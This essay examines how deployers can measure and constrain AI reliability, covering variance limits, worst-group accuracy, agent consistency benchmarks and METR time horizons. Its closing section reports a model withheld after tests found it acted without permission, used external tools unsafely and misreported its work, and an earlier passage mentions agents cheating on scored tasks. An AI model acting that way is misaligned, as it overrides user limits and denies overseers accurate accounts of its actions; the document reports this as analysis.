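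*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, separates consistency from average success by dividing pass^k by the average success rate. In Li and colleagues' results, this ratio at k = 20 is 0.71 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.31 for Kimi-K3. However, an agent that always solves the same tenth of its tasks and never solves the others would have a ratio of 1, so a deployer cannot use this measure alone either.

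Any limit on variation needs to be paired with a minimum performance requirement, because a system that always fails does not vary. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, the agent GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks of one type in all three attempts. The gap between the share of tasks it solved at least once and the share it solved every time was therefore zero, the best possible value. On another type, it solved 54% of tasks at least once and 31% every time, which gives a worse gap of 23 percentage points. An agent that never succeeds also has an outcome consistency of 1.

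### Good surprises

A floor does not solve every problem, because variance also counts unusually good results. Suppose one system scores 0.5 in every context, while another scores 0.5 in nine contexts out of ten and 0.9 in the tenth. The second is never worse, but its standard deviation is 0.12, so a limit of 0.1 excludes it and leaves the first.

Combining the mean and the standard deviation in one score does not solve this. The second system has a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so subtracting one from the other gives 0.42, below the first system's 0.5. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, note that rankings by mean and standard deviation can conflict with second-order stochastic dominance for this reason. They list one-sided measures that avoid the conflict when subtracted from the mean, including the average of the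 worst results and the absolute semideviation (the average shortfall below the system's own mean). The second system's semideviation is 0.036, so its combined score is 0.504 and it ranks first.

The semideviation is still a poor choice for a separate limit. The good context raises the second system's mean, so the nine ordinary contexts now count as shortfalls, and a limit of 0.03 would rule the system out again. Measuring the shortfall below a fixed target avoids this, and with a target of 0.5 neither system has a shortfall. A limit on a low quantile of performance across contexts also avoids the problem, since a better result in one context can never lower that quantile.

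### Levelling down

A supplier can also meet a limit on variance by making a system worse where it does well. If A misrouted 9.6% of letters in all three hospitals, its standard deviation would fall from 3.1 points to zero, but its average error would rise from 5.8% to 9.6% and no patient would benefit. Political philosophers raise the same objection, known as the levelling-down objection, against the view that equality is good in itself.

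Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method may increase the loss in the best contexts. They also warn that it cannot distinguish a context where the model has learned badly from one where the data are inherently noisy, so it can make "equally bad predictions everywhere". V-REx did poorly in their tests when some contexts were noisier than others. A deployer choosing among finished systems would avoid some of this problem by judging each context by regret instead of loss.

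A floor on average accuracy limits how far a supplier can level down. With a floor of 93%, the levelled-down version of A fails because its average accuracy is 90.4%. But B could level down to an error rate of 6.8% everywhere and still pass. One-sided limits protect better, because worsening results in a good hospital doesn't help a supplier meet them.

Supporters of V-REx can reply that coping with new contexts requires some loss of performance in familiar ones. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reduced training accuracy from 87.4% to 71.5% because it ignored a colour cue that would later be misleading. One-sided limits would have missed that danger, since the colour classifier did better than the shape classifier in both training contexts. The reply is good where the change improves performance elsewhere, but the variance alone cannot show whether it does. A deployer therefore probably does best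 to put the firm limit on a one-sided measure and treat high variance as a reason to find out what differs between contexts before using the system in a new one.

### When variation is useful

Variation between runs is an advantage if someone can check the results and a failed attempt does no harm. A programmer with automatic tests can run agent J again after a failure, and two attempts are enough 99% of the time, whereas running M again achieves nothing. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 11% every time. That model would suit the programmer far better than a company whose agent changes customers' bookings. Yao and colleagues make the same distinction between writing code, where one success among several attempts may be enough, and customer service.

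Some tasks call for varied output even when every attempt succeeds. For example, Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool would be of little use if it always returned the same ideas. They add that an agent that tries different routes to a solution may cope better with unexpected obstacles, though its work is harder to audit. Outcome consistency can still apply to such tools if success means producing acceptable output. A tool that gave a different but usable list of ideas every time would then score 1.

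## Whether a better average brings better reliability

Measuring reliability takes extra work, because a hospital has to label groups, grade losses, collect letters from other sites or run every case several times. It could skip most of this if the system with the best average performance also had the best tail performance, and there is good evidence that the two often go together.

A reliability limit can affect which product a hospital buys even if average accuracy perfectly predicts reliability. Suppose accuracy on handwriting always rose with average accuracy, so that either figure could be calculated from the other. Requiring 85% on handwriting would then be equivalent to requiring some particular average, say 95%. A hospital that always buys the most accurate product would make the same choice with or without the limit, unless no product met it. A hospital that buys the cheapest product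 with an average above 93% would have to raise that minimum to 95%. The only benefit of the relationship would be that the hospital didn't have to measure handwriting accuracy separately for every product.

### Accuracy in old and new conditions

The best evidence for redundancy comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to large neural networks. They tested each one both on held-out images from the same source as its training data and on images from changed conditions, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object, satellite images from later years, or photographs from wildlife cameras in new places.

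In a plot of one accuracy against the other, most of the models fell close to a straight line. Both axes were rescaled with the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it (50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 98% about 2). On a new version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the line explained 99.6% of the variation between models. It explained 98.4% on the satellite images, where the second score was a worst-group measure, accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

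Accuracy was usually lower in the new conditions, so the line describes a predictable loss. Miller and colleagues explain how this could happen with a simple model. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The new conditions multiply the distance between the clouds by a, multiply their scatter by g, and push them in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the push has little effect. This leaves

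> probit(new accuracy) ≈ (a/g) × probit(old accuracy)

If a/g is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy in the old conditions has 81.5% in the new ones, and a model with 95% has 87.5%. A hospital that knew this slope and wanted at least 85% accuracy at a second site could require 93.1% at the first.

The derivation assumes that the shift is independent of the classifier. This assumption fails if someone chooses the new cases to defeat the system, and it can fail if the developer pretrained the model on other data that resemble the new conditions. For wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, and the fits were looser, explaining 88% of the variation among the pretrained models and 54% among the others. Models that recognised small photographs without any training on that task also departed from the main line. If a deployer's shortlist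 mixes general-purpose models with specially trained ones, the two groups may therefore follow different lines.

In some tests the linear relationship was weak. A linear fit explained only 44% of the variation when random noise was added to each pixel independently, but 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. The most worrying exception for a hospital is Camelyon17, which tests whether models can find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95% at the new one. Miller and colleagues say the samples differ mainly because hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently.

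Models that do better in the training conditions can even do worse in new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits and satellite images after adding wrong labels. When few labels were wrong, models that did better in the training conditions also did better in the new ones, but when many were wrong, they did worse. On the satellite images, the usual pattern held if training stopped before the network had learned to reproduce the wrong labels. A hospital could see the same reversal if a supplier trained a system on its old records and these contained many misrouted letters.

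### Equal averages and different failures

A deployer's shortlist usually covers a much narrower range of quality than a set of 3,000 good and bad models. In an extreme case, all the candidates have the same average performance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) created this situation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training the same model many times and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made during training. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data.

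One experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more photographs. The table gives their average accuracy on ordinary test photographs and on three harder sets, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. One of the harder sets, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
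|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

BiT was about 10 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and did far better on every harder set, as the straight-line finding would suggest. Among copies of the same network, however, accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of accuracy on the harder sets. If scores on pixelated images were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet-50 copies would be about 11 points apart, although their scores on ordinary photographs were almost identical. The rank correlation between accuracy on ordinary photographs and accuracy on ObjectNet was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT.

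The two findings are compatible, because a correlation depends on how widely the candidates' scores are spread. For the satellite images, the line explained 98.4% of the variation. If the points are roughly normally distributed, then in a randomly chosen pair of models, the one with the better average will also do better in its worst region about 96% of the time. If a deployer instead compares models whose average scores are only a tenth as spread out, and the scatter around the line stays the same, the line explains only 38% of the variation, and the model with the better average does better in its worst region about 71% of the time. This figure approaches 50% as the candidates' average scores get closer together.

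D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained 100 versions, all with between 83.4% and 84.4% accuracy on the standard test, and ran them on 12 stress tests of difficulties such as spelling mistakes, negation and misleading word overlap. The rank correlation between standard accuracy and stress-test performance ranged from −0.07 to 0.43, and the confidence interval included zero for nine of the 12 tests.

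The benchmark has a second standard test made of other genres of text, and scores on it had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores on the first. Differences of less than a point between these models were therefore probably mostly noise, so they could not have predicted anything very well. The wide spread of stress-test scores is better evidence that the models really differed, as is the finding that models sharing a pretraining run tended to have similar scores. Scores on different stress tests also correlated only weakly with one another, except on some tests that targeted the same weakness, so a hospital cannot assume that a product that copes with spelling mistakes will cope with negation.

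Medical image classifiers showed the same pattern. Two of ten identically trained classifiers for diabetic eye disease gave similarly accurate probabilities on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but differed clearly on photographs from a fifth type that was not. Identically trained classifiers for skin conditions also varied in accuracy on one skin type by somewhat more than chance would explain, though D'Amour and colleagues describe that result as exploratory.

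When a training procedure is underspecified, a sounder model may have the same average performance as a worse one, so testing for the failure could be enough to find the sounder model without lowering that average. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, a model that ignored the misleading colour cue had a lower average in training.

### Worst groups and tails in tabular data

Average accuracy can predict one reliability measure well and another poorly. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared more than 340,000 model configurations on eight tabular datasets, with tasks such as predicting income, diabetes or reoffending. The study divided each dataset into four groups by two personal attributes, usually race and sex.

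Overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy had a median correlation of 0.87 across datasets and types of model. Gardner and colleagues conclude that choosing by overall accuracy will probably give good worst-group accuracy too, and they see this as a counterpart to the straight lines in image recognition. At its highest overall accuracy, the best model built from decision trees did at least as well on its worst group as every other method in the comparison, within the margin of error, even though it was not trained to protect any group.

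Some of this correlation is inevitable, because the worst group's cases also count towards the average. The search also included many poor configurations, which widened the range of performance and so probably raised the correlation. The result covers only four groups, defined in advance, and doesn't show whether the same pattern holds for smaller groups within them.

Accuracy and CVaR had a much less consistent relationship. For tree-based models, the configuration with the lowest CVaR usually had nearly the highest accuracy. For neural networks trained with robust objectives, models with the same CVaR could differ widely in accuracy. Choosing by CVaR instead of accuracy significantly reduced worst-group accuracy for two of those objectives, Group DRO and χ² DRO.

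This is evidence against redundancy, since accuracy did not predict the tail, but it gives little reason to use CVaR instead. A likely explanation is the same as for the "50–50" classifier, whose log loss has a low CVaR because it never makes a confident prediction. In these experiments, a deployer who wanted to protect a named group would have done better choosing by average accuracy than by CVaR.

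### Two years of AI agents

AI agents are a more direct test because their average performance has risen quickly. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The models worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test, originally had 50 airline tasks, but 24 contained mistakes such as wrong answer keys, so the researchers kept the other 26. They ran each task five times and also tried five paraphrases of it. On further runs they changed the format of the tools and data, and gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate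 language model checked the record for broken rules.

From these runs they calculated twelve measures in four dimensions. Consistency covers repeated runs, and robustness covers faults, changed formats and paraphrases. Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how badly. Predictability covers whether the agent's confidence is informative. It includes calibration, meaning that the agent should succeed on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%, and discrimination, meaning that it should be more confident on tasks it gets right than on those it fails.

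The main changes from older to newer models were:

| Measure | τ-bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | No reliable improvement | No reliable improvement |
| Coping with faults and changed formats | Near the maximum for most models | High for most models |
| Coping with paraphrases | Most leading models lose little accuracy | Several models still lose a lot |
| Calibration | Better, but agents remain overconfident | Better |
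| Discrimination | Some improvement | Flat or worse |
| Safety | Far fewer violations | Little change |

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose steadily on both. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA gives the agent more ways to fail because it has to navigate the open web on its own. If the agent reads a paraphrased question slightly differently, it may start with a different search and drift further from the answer at each step. In τ-bench's customer service tasks, only a few sequences of actions make sense, so a small misreading does less damage.

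On repeated runs, agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. The amount of computing they used varied considerably, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to predict.

Improved calibration did not always help users decide which answers to trust. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but gives its user no reason to check one answer before another. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers worked no better than setting aside answers at random. It worked modestly better only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

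The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety, which they treat as a hard constraint so that averaging can't hide a rare catastrophe. This is a sensible way to choose an agent, but it means the trend in the overall score omits one of the clearest improvements, safety on τ-bench. That improvement doesn't justify dropping the constraint, because charging or refunding the wrong amount was still the agents' most common violation, and a rare severe violation could rule an agent out for some companies.

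### What the slow trend measures

Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, so it is easy to read too much into the headline result. Suppose an old agent succeeds on 40% of tasks as originally worded and 36% when paraphrased, while a new one succeeds on 80% and 72%. Both lose a tenth of their accuracy, so both score 0.9 for coping with paraphrases. Yet a company that required 70% success on paraphrased requests would reject the old agent and accept the new one. In this example, a better average does bring better reliability in the sense that matters to a company with a fixed requirement.

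The overall score also gives a good deal of weight to behaviour that many deployers would not limit. Consistency is an average of three parts, so getting the same outcome on repeated runs counts for only a ninth of the total, as do following the same steps and using the same resources. A customer waiting for a refund probably doesn't care whether the system follows the same steps each time, though an auditor may.

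Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, even though larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways.

Another explanation is that the formula counts a task that an agent always fails as perfectly consistent. For example, a small agent that always solves 40 tasks out of 100 and never solves the rest has an outcome consistency of 1. A larger agent might always solve the same 40, solve 30 more half the time and never solve the remaining 30. Its average success would be 55%, but its consistency would be only 0.7, although it is at least as good on every task. Its chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task, averaged over tasks, would be 40.9%, slightly above the small agent's 40%. As an agent's success rate on a task rises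 from 0% to 100%, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0 and then rises back to 1.

The results on GAIA's three levels of difficulty fit this explanation. Some models were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they failed them every time. A company comparing agents should therefore look at pass^k alongside consistency, since pass^k gives no credit for dependable failure. (The published study corrects an error in how an earlier draft stated the calculation of outcome consistency, so consistency figures quoted from the draft may be wrong.)

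Results for newer models suggest that average performance and repeated success can improve together but at different rates. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Claude Opus 5 beat Kimi-K3 on both measures, but by a much larger margin on repeated success. A company that compared only the averages would have picked the better agent but badly underestimated how much more reliable it was.

The study of 15 models has other limits. It used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and a different scaffold might give different results. Its two benchmarks cover few of the jobs that agents do, and 26 tasks are too few to measure small changes. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. The researchers set temperature to zero where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use, where a higher temperature sometimes improves accuracy.

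Mistakes in a benchmark can also make agents look unreliable. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability and safety scores improved for almost all agents, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

### Near-perfect accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can still differ in whether their failures are predictable, as agents J and M did in the previous section. They accept the objection that perfect accuracy would bring reliability, since a system that never fails is consistent, robust and safe for every group. But they consider this practically irrelevant, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

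Their point about harder benchmarks applies less well to a deployer whose task stays the same. A hospital's letters do not become harder to read as language models improve, so the hospital may reach nearly perfect accuracy even while agents still struggle on the latest benchmark. It would help the hospital to know how high the average must be to guarantee that the system stays within the limit.

If a group makes up a share β of cases, its error rate is at most the overall error rate divided by β, which happens when every error falls in that group. If handwriting makes up 10% of letters, an average accuracy of 98.5% guarantees at least 85% on handwriting. The hospital would need to know that handwriting makes up at least 10% of letters, but it would not have to measure accuracy on handwriting separately. To guarantee 85% for a doctor who writes only 1.5% of the letters, the average would have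 to be about 99.8%.

A higher average success rate also raises the minimum reliability across repeated runs. At a given average, pass^k and outcome consistency are both lowest when every task has the same chance of success. Agent J is an example at 90%, with a pass^8 of 43% and a consistency of 0.64. At 99%, pass^8 must be at least 92% and consistency at least 0.96.

These guarantees cover only the conditions under which the hospital measured the average. The tissue classifiers that fell from 95% to about 50% would have passed many such tests at the familiar hospitals. A high success rate also does not limit how much harm a single failure can do.

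### Correlations within the shortlist

For accuracies between these extremes, the deployer needs to know how strongly the average and the reliability measure correlate among the systems it would consider. Including products that nobody would buy can produce a high correlation that doesn't help the deployer choose between the good ones. The hospital should leave out products below the performance floor and calculate a separate correlation for each kind of limit, since the average may predict worst-group accuracy well but be much less useful for predicting CVaR or performance at another site.

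It should also calculate the average and the reliability measure from different letters. If the same letters count towards both, a product that happens to guess a few of them correctly will look better on both measures, and the correlation will be too high.

A single shortlist rarely includes enough products to show whether better average performance goes with better reliability. With ten products and an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. Hospitals could pool results for similar products, or benchmark publishers could release results for each case, so that deployers can calculate the correlation among models whose average scores are within a point or two of one another.

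A weak correlation is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the two measures differ or that one of them is mostly noise. The hospital can check by splitting its handwritten letters in half and scoring every product on each half. If the products' scores on one half do not predict their scores on the other, the hospital needs more handwritten letters before it can compare the products on handwriting.

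## When the constraint changes which system is chosen

A reliability limit changes which system the deployer buys only if the one they would otherwise have bought fails the limit. This depends on that one system, whereas a correlation describes the whole shortlist. In the letter-routing example, a minimum of 85% on handwriting changes the choice from A to B, while a minimum of 55% leaves it at A.

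Researchers seldom test directly whether a reliability limit changes which system is chosen. They usually compare the system that does best on a common score with the one that does best on a reliability measure. If these are different systems, a strict enough limit could change the choice.

### Choosing when to stop training

Developers make a choice like this whenever they train a model, because they save versions during training and keep the one with the best validation score. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied how much the choice of score matters. They trained models by 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, then worked out which saved version a developer would keep under each of several selection rules.

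Their benchmark was an oracle that always keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. No real developer could do this, because the test results come after the choice. The table shows how far worst-group accuracy fell below the oracle's, averaged over the 12 datasets:

| Rule for keeping a version | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 2.4 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 3.4 |
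| Highest AUC | 6.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 10.2 |
| Lowest calibration error | 17.9 |

A class here is a correct answer, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy". Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the class the model handles worst, and balanced accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. Neither needs group labels, because every validation case already has its correct answer on record. Developers who have group labels can select by worst-group accuracy itself, but Yang and colleagues found that selecting by class-based measures instead lowered it by less than 2 points on average. Selecting by overall accuracy lowered it much more, and Idrissi and colleagues had earlier reported a loss of more than 20 points.

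The averages conceal large differences between datasets. Eight of the 12 have two classes, and the share of the commoner class in each follows from the imbalance figures in the paper:

| Dataset | Commoner class | Points lost, overall accuracy | Points lost, worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 90% | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 90% | 19.9 | 0.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 85% | 18.6 | 5.0 |
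| CivilComments (online comments) | 82% | 13.7 | 3.2 |
| Waterbirds | 77% | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 60% | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 57% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 98% | 8.2 | 6.9 |

In the first seven rows, selecting by overall accuracy loses more worst-group accuracy as the classes become more unequal. A model that gave the more common answer for every CheXpert image would be right 90% of the time, so overall accuracy can favour a version that does poorly on the rarer answer. The loss on CheXpert also varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Where the classes are nearly equal, the two rules led to versions with almost the same worst-group accuracy. On ImageNetBG, a set of photographs with altered backgrounds and equally common classes, the losses were 0.9 and 0.7 points.

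CXRMultisite breaks the pattern because 90% of its pneumonia patients come from one collection of X-rays and 90% of its healthy patients come from another. A model that only recognised the collection would classify 90% of each class correctly, so worst-class accuracy would not reveal that it was wrong about every healthy patient from the first collection. Worst-class accuracy would reveal this kind of shortcut on Waterbirds, where the validation set splits each kind of bird equally between backgrounds, so a model that used only the background would score 50% on both classes.

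Yang and colleagues found that as worst-group accuracy rose, balanced accuracy rose too, but worst-case precision fell. Precision is the share of cases given a label for which that label is correct. Suppose the hospital's software also flags urgent letters, which make up 100 of every 1,000. At one setting it flags 60 urgent letters and 10 routine ones. At a more sensitive setting it flags 90 urgent letters and 90 routine ones.

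| Measure | First setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Precision of urgent flags | 86% | 50% |

If the hospital requires at least 80% on the worst class, it has to use the second setting. Staff then have to check 90 false alarms instead of 10 to catch 30 more urgent letters. That is probably worthwhile if a check takes a minute. If the flag sends a patient for surgery, the hospital would also want to set a minimum precision.

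### Ranking language models

Someone choosing a language model from a leaderboard may see only its mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that it wins. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one, so a slightly better answer on one question can make up for a disastrous answer on another.

Nitsure and colleagues compared rankings by win rate with rankings by stochastic dominance. They used answers from 12 models to 5,000 instructions, each scored on eight automatic measures of quality. For each answer, they converted every score into a percentile among all the models' answers, then took the geometric mean of the eight percentiles, which penalises an answer that fails badly on one measure. With just two measures, an answer at the 90th percentile on one and the 10th on the other would score 0.3, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5.

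One model rarely dominates another completely, so they ranked the models by how nearly each one dominated the rest. First-order dominance compares quantiles, whereas second-order dominance compares CVaR. For comparison, they also repeated the ranking with scores that ChatGPT had given the answers. Five of the 12 models ranked as follows:

| Model | Mean win rate | First-order dominance | Second-order dominance | Second-order, ChatGPT's scores |
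|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Vicuna | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

Flan-T5 drops from the middle of the ranking to the bottom, which Nitsure and colleagues present as a warning against win rates. A buyer who had ruled out the top five models for other reasons might well have chosen it, but one who wanted the best model would have picked Open Assistant under every rule. The win-rate and second-order rankings order 53 of the 66 pairs of models the same way, and 10 of the 13 disagreements involve Flan-T5 or StableLM, another model with a poor tail.

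If Open Assistant were unavailable, ranking by win rate would put Alpaca first, while ranking by second-order dominance would put ChatGLM first. This reversal is less secure, because ChatGLM falls to sixth with ChatGPT's scores. Second place depended at least as much on how answers were scored as on how much weight the tail received.

The experiment is also weaker evidence against averages than it may appear, because a win rate is not an average score. Flan-T5 still ranked eleventh under first-order dominance, which gives the tail no special weight, so its average score was probably low too. If so, a buyer who ranked by average score would have avoided it without a tail limit.

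The ranking of models can also depend on the prompts they receive. In a second experiment, five models continued about 10,000 highly toxic openings and 10,000 harmless ones, and software rated the toxicity of the continuations. By second-order dominance, MPT 30B was the safest of the five on toxic openings but came fourth on harmless ones, where Llama 2 7B came first. By this criterion, a deployer who expects mostly harmless prompts would choose Llama 2 7B, while one who expects toxic prompts would choose MPT 30B. The ranking on toxic openings changed when the software rated each opening together with its continuation, with Llama 2 70B first and MPT 30B fourth.

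Falcon 40B ranked last on each of the two sets separately, but ahead of Llama 2 70B when the sets were pooled. This can happen because a model's rank depends on how nearly it dominates all its rivals, and pooling changes those comparisons. Deployers should therefore look at each kind of prompt separately, even if a combined ranking accounts for the tail.

Small changes in the wording of questions could also change which system is chosen. Rabanser and colleagues found that several agents still lose a lot of accuracy when questions are paraphrased. If only one of two agents with similar averages has this problem, their ranking could reverse.

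### Success half the time or four times in five

A deployer can also ask for a higher success rate. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI agents work on their own, reports results for two success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically take over tasks the agent completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks it completes four times in five. METR's original set of 170 tasks gave these results for three models:

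| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 26 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | about 30 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |

The first two rows come from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the third from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beats GPT-5 on both horizons, so a buyer comparing those two would make the same choice on either measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had recorded, but its 80% horizon is slightly shorter than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

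This is possible because METR fits a curve to each agent's results, in which the log-odds of success fall steadily as the logarithm of task length rises. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 is flatter. The horizons in the table imply these success rates:

| Task length for a person | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 79% |
| 4 hours | 42% | 53% |

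The curves cross at about 40 minutes, where both agents succeed about 76% of the time. A company that requires 80% success on half-hour tasks would have to reject Claude Opus 4.5 over a difference of one percentage point. If it also has four-hour tasks, its success rate on those would be 11 points lower.

The measurements are too uncertain to support that decision. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 80% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 9 to 80 minutes, so a three-minute lead is little evidence of a real difference. A commenter in the forum discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* argued that chance could explain the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and that the evidence of a widening gap between the two horizons was weak.

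The intervals for the 50% horizon also overlap, at 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, according to METR (2026), 110 to 1,268 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models in much the same way, so overlap alone doesn't show that there is doubt about which agent ranks higher. Comparing the two agents task by task would be a better test.

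METR later enlarged its set to 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated 50% horizon rose to 320 minutes on the larger set, with a narrower interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR's announcement includes no new estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and no 80% horizons, so we can't tell from it whether the reversal was real.

Other decisions by the tester or the deployer can change the measured horizon by more than three minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 2 h 42 min to 3 h 28 min. Counting attempts that gained their score by cheating would have raised it to 3 h 50 min. METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold in place of its own, though on a slightly different set of tasks. The deployer therefore chooses a combination of model and scaffold, and a limit may rule out one combination but allow another with the same model.

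An 80% horizon is still an average over tasks of a given length, so it doesn't limit how often a system fails on any particular task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

Many deployers would want a success rate far above 80%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the two fitted curves to 99% gives horizons of about 36 seconds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 7 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5, which shows how short the tasks would have to be. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. This supports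 the view that average performance and reliability improve together over the years, but two models released in the same month can still depart from the trend in opposite directions.

METR ran five models on the original tasks with both its old and new test software, and their order did not change. From lowest to highest, the order was GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, although GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. The models' 50% horizons ranged from under ten minutes to more than four hours, so small changes could occur without altering the order.

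### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra the following month, as The Wall Street Journal first reported. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that internal tests had found the model better than before at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop early, but worse at staying within the limits that users set. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or failed to tell users accurately what it was doing.

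OpenAI's customers kept the models they already had. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that these included GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, released after it and a week before the news. The customers went without a model that could do more on its own, at least until OpenAI finds and corrects the cause of the problem.

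OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks like the result of a reliability limit, because a gain in capability did not make up for unauthorised actions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reports its work. But OpenAI judged the model against its alignment standards, and the press reports give no numerical limit or failure rates for it.

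Other rules would have led to the same result. Jain also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, which would fit a weighted score with a heavy penalty for exceeding permission. OpenAI might instead require each model to be no worse than its predecessor, a rule GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed because it was more deceptive. The company was also under scrutiny after several incidents with its agents, so the test results may not have been the only reason for its decision. The case shows that a developer will hold back a more capable model because of how it fails, but not which selection rule the developer used.

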